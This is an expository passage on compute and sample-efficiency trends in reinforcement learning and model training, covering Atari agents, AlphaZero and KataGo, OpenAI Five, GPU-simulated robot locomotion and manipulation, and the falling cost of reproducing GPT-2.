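| Target score | Main estimate | Only results that set a record | Every moment up to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 months | 8.2 months | 12.2 months |
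| DDQN | 9.9 months | 6.5 months | 12.8 months |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| C51 | 17.8 months | 1.2 months | 42.6 months |

With a doubling time of 10.8 months, the play needed falls about tenfold in three years, and with one of 17.8 months it falls fourfold. The C51 figure is very unstable because the record for that target changed only once in three years. A fit to only the record-setting results gives a steep line through two points, but including the long period afterwards with no new record makes the line nearly flat. The estimates for DQN and DDQN are steadier and give a better idea of the pace of progress.

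Even those have biases in both directions. DQN's published training curve falls further short of its reported final score than most others do, which makes later progress look larger. MuZero reached a median of 731% within 200 million frames, but Dorner left it out because it had no usable curve. Progress was also uneven, with hardly any in 2016 and a burst in 2017. The record from 2018 still stood in 2020.

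EfficientZero provides a rough check on the trend. On the 26 games of Atari 100k, DQN's median score was 96%, and EfficientZero passed it in November 2021 with a 500th of the frames. This implies that sample efficiency doubled every nine months after DQN, slightly faster than Dorner's main estimate. But the comparison covers fewer than half of the 57 games, and EfficientZero needed its billions of imagined steps to achieve some of the saving.

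### Games with rare rewards

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points. DQN explores by pressing a random button now and then, which almost never produces the whole sequence. Until it does, DQN has no reward to learn from, and faster play alone doesn't help much. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game was as hard for standard algorithms on the GPU as on the original emulator.

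A learned model has the same problem, since it can't learn about a reward that the player has never received. Montezuma's Revenge isn't one of the 26 games in Atari 100k, but Private Eye, in which a detective searches a city for clues, is hard for similar reasons. The testers scored 69,571 points, while EfficientZero scored 96.7 and EfficientZero V2 scored 99.8, both about 0.1% on the human-normalised scale. In Freeway, a chicken earns a point only by getting all the way across a busy road. The testers scored 29.6 points and EfficientZero scored 21.8, but EfficientZero V2 scored zero despite its record median.

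Progress on such games came from better exploration. Go-Explore keeps a list of places it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. Agent57 gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it can learn before it scores any points. It also trains a range of strategies, some of which explore more than others, and learns which to use in each game.

Agent57 beat the testers on all 57 games. Fan points out that MuZero had a higher mean and median, but Agent57 does better when each game's score is capped at 100%, which gives more weight to the games where programs still fall short. Go-Explore had a higher mean than Agent57, largely because of huge scores on a few hard games, but did poorly on easier ones such as Breakout and Boxing.

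Better exploration made it possible to learn these games, but learning them still took a lot of play. Agent57 used up to 500 times as much play as DQN, and that much play would have taken decades without parallel players.

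## Go and Dota 2, learned by self-play

In most Atari games, the learner plays against opponents that never improve. Learning Go or Dota 2 requires a skilled opponent, and strong human players are too few and too slow to train a program over millions of games. In self-play, the learner plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and the games stay close.

Self-play on this scale needs a simulator. A short program can simulate Go perfectly by applying the same rules as a real game. It is also fast, since nobody has to wait for a human to think. The amount of experience then depends only on how much computing the developer can pay for.

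### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 10^170 legal positions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), hand-written rules for judging positions worked in chess but failed in Go, where the value of a stone depends on the whole board. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions in human experts' games and then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

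AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games and began with random moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that it reached superhuman level within days, after five million games against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

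A longer run took 40 days and, according to the news report *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, 30 million games. Elo ratings predict the odds of winning from the difference between two players' ratings, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. DeepMind (2017) puts the AlphaGo that beat Lee at about 3,700 points, a later version called Master at about 4,800, and AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000 after the long run.

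AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes using 5,000 TPUs to play games and 64 newer TPUs to update the network. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. On one chip, the same amount of play would have taken more than four and a half years. AlphaZero also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, by 60 games to 40.

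### How search produces better targets

The result of a Go game gives little information about which moves were good. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero get a much more detailed training target from tree search, the look-ahead method that EfficientZero later used for Atari games.

The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move and a value that estimates who will win. Before each real move, the program runs hundreds of simulations using the actual rules of the game instead of a learned model, and averages the network's value estimates for the positions they reach.

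At every step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score. In KataGo, a later program of the same kind, the formula is

score = average value + 1.1 × network's probability × √(simulations so far) / (1 + simulations through this move)

The first part favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations, 80 of them through move A and 5 through move B. The network gave A a probability of 60% and B only 10%, but the average value so far is 0.45 for A and 0.60 for B. A scores 0.45 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.53. B scores 0.60 + 1.1 × 0.1 × 10 / 6, or about 0.78, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it might end up with 500 of 800 simulations.

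Those counts become the training target. The target for B is 62.5%, and the update raises the network's probability for B from 10% towards that figure. The network's value estimate moves towards the final result of the game. Silver and colleagues combine the two errors in one loss function:

loss = (result − value)² − sum over moves of (share of simulations × log of probability) + penalty for large weights

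Every searched position now gives the network a comparison of all the moves in that position, even if the player went on to lose. The search can improve on the network's first guess because it checks how the opponent could reply. A better network then makes the next search stronger, which produces better training targets.

Search is also why AlphaZero needed so many chips for self-play. At 800 simulations per move, a 150-move game takes around 120,000 network evaluations.

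### KataGo and the claim of a fifty-fold saving

Facebook used a great deal of computing power to repeat the AlphaZero approach with its program ELF OpenGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo with far fewer chips.

| Program | Chips for self-play | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | several days | about 41 TPU-years |
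| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo still played 4.2 million games, not many fewer than AlphaGo Zero played in its shorter run. Wu made six main changes to the training process, then tested each by leaving it out of a run of about two days. The last column shows how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each change.

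| Change | How it works | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | Searches thoroughly on a quarter of turns and briefly on the rest | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration, cleaned targets | Gives unusual moves a minimum number of simulations, then removes the wasted ones from the target | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | Passes information about the whole board to every part of it | 1.60× |
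| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move too | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much the winner will lead | 1.65× |
| Go-specific features | Supplies facts such as which stones are in danger of capture, and shortens endgames | 1.55× |

KataGo varies its search length because the network's two outputs have conflicting training needs. The value estimate is trained on game results, and each game gives only one result, so it benefits from many quick games. The move probabilities need long searches, because a short search rarely departs from the network's original probabilities. KataGo therefore plays most moves after a short search, to finish more games, and trains only on the turns where it searched for longer.

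Predicting ownership helps with credit assignment. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. A wrong ownership prediction produces a large error for that corner, so the network should need fewer games to correct it.

The claim of a fifty-fold saving is correct for chip-time. ELF used 74 GPU-years and KataGo used 1.4 on the same type of GPU, a ratio of about 53. Wu's rough count of network evaluations, adjusted for network size, gave about the same ratio. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF, so the saving did not come from weaker play.

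The six changes explain only part of this. Together they give a factor of about 9.1, the product of 3.6 from the first four and 2.6 from the two that rely on knowledge of Go. Wu suspects the true total is higher, because several changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. Differences in software may explain some of the rest.

KataGo also saved compute in ways the table doesn't show. It mixed long and short searches, averaging 225 simulations per move at first and 400 later, while ELF used 1,600. It also started with a small network that needed about a twenty-fourth as much compute to run as the final one, and it didn't switch to full size until day 7.5.

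KataGo used only about a tenth as much computing as Leela Zero, another open copy of AlphaZero, which volunteers trained over several years. That comparison is also rough, because Leela Zero had a larger final network but lost time to early bugs. Tenfold is probably a better estimate of how much computing Wu's ideas saved, since the fiftyfold figure partly reflects how much ELF used. Neither figure is much help in comparing KataGo with AlphaZero, which ran on different chips. ELF also finished sooner than KataGo, because it had over 70 times as many GPUs. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) supports the general finding that KataGo reached superhuman level much faster than either ELF or Leela Zero.

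KataGo's developers later used far more compute to make it stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of later networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the original run.

### More training or more search

AlphaZero-style programs can use compute for training or for searching before each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can substitute for the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using a single GPU for each run.

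On the largest board, a player trained with ten times more compute needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. If it had needed 64 simulations per move, it now needed about four. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. He suggests that the two are comparable because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a program is trained once and searches at every move, so extra training makes most sense for a program that will play a lot of games.

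Within the range where players were still improving, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the time. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, or about 118,000-fold from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar relations between compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago.

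### Why Dota 2 is harder

Dota 2 has a far longer horizon than Go, and the five players on each team have to cooperate. Berner and colleagues used five copies of a single network, one for each hero (the character a player controls). Each copy received nearly the same information, plus a signal identifying the hero it controlled.

Dota 2 also runs in real time, and OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues' system, chose an action every 0.13 seconds. AlphaZero's kind of search would be hard to use here because it requires the exact current position, but most of the map is hidden, and because there are thousands of possible actions at each moment. OpenAI Five therefore took its actions directly from the network, without searching.

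OpenAI Five learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that later researchers also ran on the GPU-based Atari games. PPO makes actions more likely if they brought more reward than the network predicted, and limits how far a single update can change the network's behaviour. Without search to provide a detailed target for each action, OpenAI Five had to learn from rewards, and it needed enormous batches to average out the noise.

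Berner and colleagues also simplified the game. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes and couldn't use items that let a player control several units. Hand-written code decided which items to buy and in what order.

### Ten months of training

OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Restarts and abandoned changes took up some of that period, leaving 180 days of actual training. Berner and colleagues say it trained for 25 times as long as AlphaGo, with batches 50 to 150 times as large.

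On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none. By then, updating the network had taken 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day). That is about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 140,000 times as much as AlexNet. This figure leaves out most of the project's computing. Updates accounted for about 30% of the cost, running the network during games another 30%, and running the games themselves another 30%.

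OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days to see whether unusual tactics could defeat it. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It lost 42 games to 29 different teams.

The developers ran each Dota 2 game at about half its normal speed because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once, which increased the total amount of play. A game could take two hours, and at first the developers waited for it to finish before using the data. By then the network had gone through thousands of updates, and learning from such old play was often useless or harmful, so the developers switched to sending data after every 34 seconds of play.

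OpenAI Five learned faster from newly played games, and the simulator could supply them. In small experiments early in training, data that was about eight versions of the network out of date slowed learning considerably, even though eight versions took only a few minutes. Reusing each moment of play two or three times could halve the speed of learning. EfficientZero, by contrast, trained on each moment of its Atari play about 300 times.

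### What larger batches bought

Berner and colleagues also tested how much time adding machines saved. Their baseline used 64 GPUs for updates and batches of about 123,000 moments of play. With eight times the machines and batches eight times larger, training reached a given skill level about 2.5 times faster, but used about 3.2 times as much compute in total.

They estimated that a two-month run would have taken five months with the smaller batch. The experiment covered only the first week or so of training, and they didn't adjust the learning rate for each batch size. They expected larger batches to help more later in training, which fits the finding from image recognition that the critical batch size grows as a network improves.

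### Changing the network during training

While OpenAI Five was learning Dota 2, the publisher kept updating the game and OpenAI kept changing the system. Restarting training after every change would have taken too long, so OpenAI developed a method it called surgery, which carries the learned weights over into a changed network.

Suppose part of a network computes 2 × a + 3 × b, and the developers want to add a third input, c. If they give c a weight of 0, the output stays the same, so the player loses no skill, and training can later change that weight if c proves useful. In August 2018, the developers used surgery to double the size of the network's memory, which raised the number of weights from 44 million to 157 million. Zeros wouldn't work there, so they gave the new connections small random weights.

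The developers of OpenAI Five learned to introduce new game features gradually, first in a few training games and eventually in all of them. When the system first took over a decision that hand-written code had been making, it made the decision badly and changed the rest of its strategy to compensate. The developers performed more than 20 "surgeries", or changes to the model or game environment during training, about one every two weeks. One let them move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG.

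Afterwards, OpenAI trained a new system, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, with the final network design. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of what OpenAI Five needed. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

The fivefold saving came from knowing at the start what the developers had spent ten months finding out, not from a better learning algorithm, since Rerun also used PPO. Surgery had probably also held back OpenAI Five, which levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached. But training from scratch for two months after each of the 20 or so changes would have taken about 40 months instead of ten.

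DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, another real-time game with hidden information, at about the same time. Berner and colleagues describe its network as similar to OpenAI Five's but its training as different. OpenAI Five mostly played against its latest version, while AlphaStar trained in a league of players, some of which learned to beat particular others. AlphaStar also used records of human games to guide decisions such as what order to construct buildings in. OpenAI Five's developers handled comparable decisions about items with hand-written code. During training, the part of AlphaStar that estimated the value of a position could use information hidden from the part that chose actions. AlphaStar reached professional level, so self-play against mostly recent copies was not the only workable way to learn such games.

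### How the need for experience grows with the horizon

OpenAI Five didn't have to trace a victory all the way back through 20,000 actions. Like DQN, it discounted later rewards, and Berner and colleagues describe how far ahead it looked with

horizon in seconds = seconds per action / (1 − discount)

A discount of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes, or around 1,400 actions. A skilled player won more games after further training with a longer horizon, and the gains continued up to the longest horizons tested, between 6 and 12 minutes.

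Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how much more experience a longer horizon requires. To change the horizon and nothing else, they turned handwritten digit recognition into a game. The player receives an image, names the digit, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right. It then receives another random image, whatever it answered.

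The best way to learn this game is to credit each reward to the answer just before it. Hilton and colleagues made the learner also credit the rewards that followed, over a horizon they varied from 1 to 256 steps. The later rewards have nothing to do with the answer, so they only add noise to the gradient, and the noise grows in proportion to the horizon. Keeping the gradient equally accurate takes a proportionally larger batch. They therefore expected

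experience needed = fixed amount + extra amount per step × horizon

If the fixed amount were a million attempts and the extra amount 10,000 per step, a horizon of 10 would take 1.1 million attempts, a horizon of 100 would take 2 million and a horizon of 1,000 would take 11 million. Lengthening a short horizon adds little to the total, but once the horizon is long enough, making it ten times longer takes nearly ten times as many attempts. When Hilton and colleagues counted the attempts needed for 99% accuracy, the results fit a straight line of this kind closely, though less well for short horizons and large networks.

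This is encouraging for long tasks, since the experience needed grows only in proportion to the horizon. But the digit game leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. A wrong answer doesn't affect later images, and the learner never has to discover a long sequence of actions before it gets any reward. If it did, the number of attempts needed could grow exponentially with the length of that sequence, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Jones's sevenfold increase per board size also shows how quickly the compute needed can rise when a bigger game adds both positions to learn and moves to play.

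Hilton and colleagues also trained networks to play a one-on-one version of Dota 2. To use compute most efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on this game as on the digit game with a horizon of 1. They think the games' different horizons could explain much of that gap, but they didn't test this. They also roughly estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match an ideally large network trained for five billion steps. By that estimate, the network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as the person.

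*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises both this work and Jones's for not checking whether their formulas could predict new results. That seems a little harsh on Jones, who predicted results on larger boards from those on smaller ones. The paper also argues that there are no scaling laws for reinforcement learning environments in general, so a formula from Hex or digit recognition may not apply to another task.

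OpenAI Five remains the stronger evidence that scale can make a long-horizon goal learnable, because it beat the best human team with an existing algorithm. The developers still had to choose useful rewards, restrict the game and train on recent play. They also needed more play than anything but a simulator could provide. In its first 42 days, Rerun made about 1.7 million updates, each on nearly a million moments of play, for a total of roughly 7,000 years of one team's play. Collecting that much experience from people in the same time would have required more than 60,000 teams of five playing day and night.

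## Robots that learn to walk in simulation

Physical robots can practise only in real time, and Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) warned in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that long trial and error can damage legged robots. Their algorithm needed few enough trials that it could teach a real four-legged robot, Minitaur, to walk.

Most researchers train the network in a simulator and then copy it to the robot. A simulated fall does no damage, and thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. But a robot simulator only approximates a real robot and its surroundings, whereas a Go simulator reproduces the game exactly.

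### A robot hand and a computing cluster

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. They used PPO and the same training software as OpenAI Five. A cluster of 6,144 processor cores simulated the hands, and eight GPUs updated the network. The cluster produced about two years of experience per hour, so the roughly 100 years needed to learn the task took about 50 hours.

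A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues moved on to a harder object in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, so the network only had to learn to carry them out with the robot's fingers. Training still took several months on 64 GPUs and 920 32-core machines, and used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

### Moving the physics onto the GPU

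In both projects, as with conventional Atari emulators, data had to move between the processors that ran the simulation and the GPUs that trained the network. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) reports that such transfers can be up to 50 times slower than the GPU's own processing.

*Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator from the chip company NVIDIA that removes these transfers. The physics, sensor readings, rewards and network updates all stay on one GPU, as they later did in the GPU-based Atari games. On OpenAI's block task, a simulated hand managed 20 successful rotations in a row after less than an hour of training on a single GPU. Makoviychuk and colleagues put the training time on OpenAI's cluster at 30 hours. A network with memory reached 37 in a row after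 about six hours, compared with 17 hours for OpenAI. The comparison isn't exact, because the NVIDIA team used a different reward and left out some of the difficulties that OpenAI had simulated, such as delays between a command and the movement. They also didn't test the trained networks on a real hand.

Part of the gain came from simulating thousands of robots in parallel on the GPU, and part came from keeping the data there. Comparing Isaac Gym with an earlier NVIDIA simulator helps to separate the two. The earlier simulator also ran the physics on a GPU, but it copied the results to the CPU to calculate rewards and then copied them back. Isaac Gym trained a simulated humanoid to run in under four minutes, four times faster than the earlier system. The newer GPU probably accounts for some of that speedup, but because both systems ran the physics on a GPU, this comparison shows the benefit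 of avoiding the copying better than the comparison with OpenAI's cluster does.

### Four thousand robots on one chip

Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. It learned to walk on rough ground, including slopes, stairs and obstacles, in under 20 minutes, using 4,096 simulated copies on one workstation GPU. Learning to walk on flat ground took less than four minutes. Earlier projects needed 12 hours to train a robot that crossed rough ground without sensing it in advance, and 82 to 120 hours for robots that could sense the terrain.

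The network set new target positions for each robot's joints 50 times a second. Each update used 24 consecutive actions from every robot, or 98,304 in total. The 1,500 updates in training therefore used 147 million actions, which would take one physical robot 34 days of nonstop walking.

Adding robots shortened training almost proportionally, up to about 4,000 robots. But with more robots, each one has to take fewer steps between updates to keep the batch the same size. PPO learned poorly with fewer than about 25 steps per robot, or half a second of walking, because it needs rewards from several moments to estimate how good an action was. Larger batches let Rudin and colleagues use more robots before performance dropped, but made training longer.

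They also made the terrain harder as the robots improved. Each robot started on easy ground and moved up a level when it walked off the edge of its eight-metre square. If it covered less than half the distance it should have, it moved down a level. Steps rose from 5 to 20 centimetres and slopes from 0 to 25 degrees. After 500 updates, the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs, and after 1,000 they had reached the hardest level of every terrain. All the levels were side by side in one simulated landscape, so the program only had to move a robot to change its level.

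Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, walking also gave the robots frequent feedback, with reward at every step for moving at the requested speed.

The finished network then controlled a real ANYmal, which walked up and down stairs and over obstacles. The robot mapped the ground with laser scans. Errors in the map made it less reliable than in simulation, especially at high speed, so Rudin and colleagues limited it to 0.6 metres per second. The 20-minute result is strong evidence about training speed but weaker evidence about how well the robot walked, because they give success rates only for the simulated robot. They also acknowledge that an ANYmal trained more slowly in another project coped better with bad conditions.

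### Humanoids, from tens of hours to under a minute

Humanoid robots have many joints to control and fall easily. *FastTD3* (2025) introduced an algorithm for movement and manipulation tasks that earlier algorithms took tens of hours to learn or failed to learn. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) released *MuJoCo Playground*, free software that trains robots in minutes on a single GPU. They transferred the learned behavior to real humanoids, a four-legged robot, a hand and an arm without further training.

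In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, on one gaming GPU. The simulated robots had to follow speed commands on rough ground while the simulator pushed them and varied their weight and grip. The team used FastTD3 and a related algorithm, FastSAC, both of which reuse stored experience, as DQN does. PPO, which discards experience after using it, took longer to learn the same task. Simulating rough ground was often the slowest part of training, so reusing each step saved time. Both robots then walked in the real world. With four GPUs, the G1 also learned to imitate human movements, and the real robot completed a dance more than two minutes long.

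Seo and colleagues explain that a 15-minute training run matters, even when a robot will use the result for much longer, because developers have to train repeatedly. They train a network, try it on the robot, fix something the simulator got wrong and train again. If each run takes hours, they can make only a few of these attempts in a day. Faster training has also made the work accessible to beginners. *mjlab* (2026) describes another GPU-based simulation framework and reports that students new to reinforcement learning used it to train walking robots in a course at Berkeley.

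In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) cut training time on Seo and colleagues' walking task to 46 seconds with four data-centre GPUs. Their program XSoma learns a model of how the robot moves and trains the controller on walks of about one second that the model predicts. Because the model is a formula, XSoma can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the reward, which PPO has to estimate from many sampled actions. XSoma needed an eighth as many simulator steps as FastSAC and, on a single GPU, finished 3.8 times faster, in 2.5 minutes.

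The extra GPUs helped only after Bohlinger and Peters changed the order of work. Training through a learned model requires many small operations to run one after another, so a more powerful chip barely speeds it up. They put data collection and model training on one GPU while three others each calculated an update to the controller. The updates relied on slightly outdated versions of the model and controller, but the time saved more than made up for that.

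The 46 seconds exclude start-up, which takes 20 to 40 seconds if the computer has already compiled the program and up to about three minutes otherwise. The ground varied in height by only a few centimetres, so the terrain was much easier than ANYmal's stairs. XSoma has so far controlled only simulated robots.

| Task | Hardware | Training time | Tried on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a block (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | 6,144 processor cores, 8 GPUs | about 50 hours | yes |
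| Handling a Rubik's cube (Akkaya and colleagues) | 29,440 processor cores, 64 GPUs | several months | yes |
| Turning a block (Makoviychuk and colleagues) | 1 GPU | under 1 hour | no |
| Four-legged walking, stairs (Rudin and colleagues) | 1 GPU | under 20 minutes | yes |
| Humanoid walking, rough ground (Seo and colleagues) | 1 GPU | 15 minutes | yes |
| Humanoid walking, rough ground (Bohlinger and Peters) | 4 GPUs | 46 seconds | no |

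### Closing the gap with randomised physics

A network can learn to exploit details of a simulator that are wrong in reality. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics from one attempt to the next. Andrychowicz and colleagues multiplied the masses of the block and the hand's parts by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, and friction by 0.7 to 1.3. They also added delays, slack in the motors and small random forces. A network that works across these variations is more likely to work on the real hand, whose exact properties nobody knows.

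They tested this by counting how many rotations the real hand completed in a row, up to 50. The median over ten trials was 13 for the network trained with every kind of randomisation, 2 for the one trained without varied physics, and 0 for the one trained with no randomisation. The first network had a median of 50 in simulation, so part of the gap between simulation and reality remained.

Randomisation also made the task much slower to learn. In a simulator with fixed physics, the hand needed about three years of simulated experience, which took 1.5 hours of training. With full randomisation it needed 100 years, which took 50 hours, so nearly all the computing was used to make the network robust.

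The network's memory seems to have helped it adjust to each version of the physics. After the network had handled a block for five seconds, the contents of its memory were enough to predict in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Networks without memory achieved a median of only 3 or 3.5 rotations on the real hand.

Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of how much to randomise each property of the simulation. Their program started with a single value for each property and tested the network at the edges of the current ranges. It widened a range if the network did well at its edge and narrowed it if the network did badly. After almost 14 days of training, this method reached a median of 11.5 block rotations on the real robot hand, compared with 1 for manually chosen ranges. A longer and larger run reached 42. Each result comes from only ten trials, but the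 differences are large.

Simulated images need randomising too. When trained without randomisation, the system that located the Rubik's cube in camera pictures was off by about 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real pictures. Randomising colours, lighting and camera positions cut the error on real pictures to about 8 degrees.

ANYmal needed milder measures. Rudin and colleagues varied the ground's friction, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robots every ten seconds. ANYmal's motors contain springs and are hard to simulate, so the team used a neural network to predict the force they produce.

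### Why hands are harder than legs

A walking robot mostly touches the world with its feet, so Rudin and colleagues could speed up the simulation by ignoring contact at most other parts of the body. When a robot hand turns an object, several fingers repeatedly touch and release it, and a small error can make the hand drop it. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a simulator that treats everything as rigid, although real fingertips deform. Soft objects would presumably make this mismatch worse.

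The hand also had trouble with other objects. With an eight-sided prism instead of a block, it managed a median of 30 rotations in simulation and 5 in reality. With a ball, it never managed more than a few. The real hand sometimes got stuck because an object caught on a screw hole that the simulator didn't include. Makoviychuk and colleagues report that a real three-fingered robot, trained in Isaac Gym to move a cube into position, succeeded 55% of the time.

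Touch is another weak point. Andrychowicz and colleagues left out the hand's touch sensors because their readings depended on things like temperature and air pressure, which are hard to simulate. The newer object-rotating system in *DexMani* (2026) does use touch, but reduces each reading to contact or no contact. It still relies on domain randomisation and does no further training on the real robot. Even with GPU simulation, training a hand under randomised physics took about a day in *DeXtreme* (2022), far longer than learning to walk takes.

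### Learning on the robot itself

Training on a physical robot avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but the robot has to withstand the training. Andrychowicz and colleagues only tested finished networks on their robot hand, and breakages were still one of their main difficulties. Repairs also changed how the hand behaved. They note that earlier robot hands trained on real hardware had only a few trials, so they could learn only simple behaviour.

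Walking has proved more practical to learn this way. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reports that a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes without a learned model of its movements. Another project, DayDreamer, used learned models to train physical robots.

A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 60,000 actions in 20 minutes. Rudin and colleagues' simulated robots took 147 million in the same time, about 2,500 times as many.

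## Retraining GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, took OpenAI a week to train in 2019. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, trained a slightly better model in three hours. The target had not changed in those seven years, so this is an unusually clean comparison. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for time and cost:

| | OpenAI, 2019 | Karpathy, January 2026 |
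|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 TPU v3 | 8 H100 GPUs |
| Training time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours |
| Chip-hours | 5,376 | 24 |
| Cost | about $43,000 | about $73 |
| CORE score | 0.2565 | 0.2585 |

CORE combines the results of 22 tests of language models. The cost fell 600-fold, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Both costs are rental prices for a single training run and leave out the research that preceded it. The $43,000 figure is based on a price of $8 an hour, which was Google's rate for a TPU device with four chips, so the gap in chip-hours may be wider than the table shows.

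### Dividing up the 600-fold saving

Karpathy's write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, attributes the lower cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Hardware's share can be roughly estimated from the chips' peak speeds. A TPU v3 device could perform 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second for $8 an hour, and an H100 can perform 9.9 × 10^14 for about $3. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks training times for Karpathy's software, puts the compute of the January run at 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI never published the number of tokens GPT-2 trained on, but a common estimate is 100 billion, which would mean about 9 × 10^20 FLOP.

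| | 2019 | January 2026 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 6× |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 9 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 21× |
| Utilisation | 11% | 50% | 4.5× |

The three savings multiply to roughly 600. If GPT-2 trained on 200 billion tokens, the saving in compute would be twice as large and the saving from utilisation half as large. Cheaper chips account for only about a factor of six, and that figure doesn't depend on the guessed token count.

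The 2026 model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, one-eleventh of the estimate for GPT-2, and needed about half as much arithmetic per token.

Much of the saving had come by 2024, when Karpathy reproduced GPT-2's performance for $576, about 75 times less than the original cost. METR cites a similar figure from the researcher Hans Gundlach. Karpathy's replication made a single pass through about 30 billion tokens of better-filtered text, so data and its use account for roughly a factor of three. Assuming a factor of six for hardware leaves about four for software that kept the chips busier. A more generous estimate of the H100's speed would put the hardware gain at ten, leaving only 2.5 for software.

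### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many of the algorithms Karpathy used in 2026 came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants train a small language model (about 124 million parameters) on eight H100s. The number of chips is fixed, so nobody can win by adding more, the way teams did in the race to train ResNet-50.

Timing stops when the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on text it hasn't trained on. At that loss, it gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 27. The rules, which Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces, forbid changing the text or its order. Results vary by chance, so a new record needs enough runs to show that the average loss is low enough, with less than a 1% probability of a fluke.

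The starting program took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The time fell to three minutes in the first eight months, and halving that took another 14.

In those first eight months, the number of training tokens fell nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, while training time fell 15-fold. The time per token therefore hardly changed, and almost all of the speedup came from learning more from each token. The original program already used the chips well, so contestants had more to gain by reducing the arithmetic than by speeding it up.

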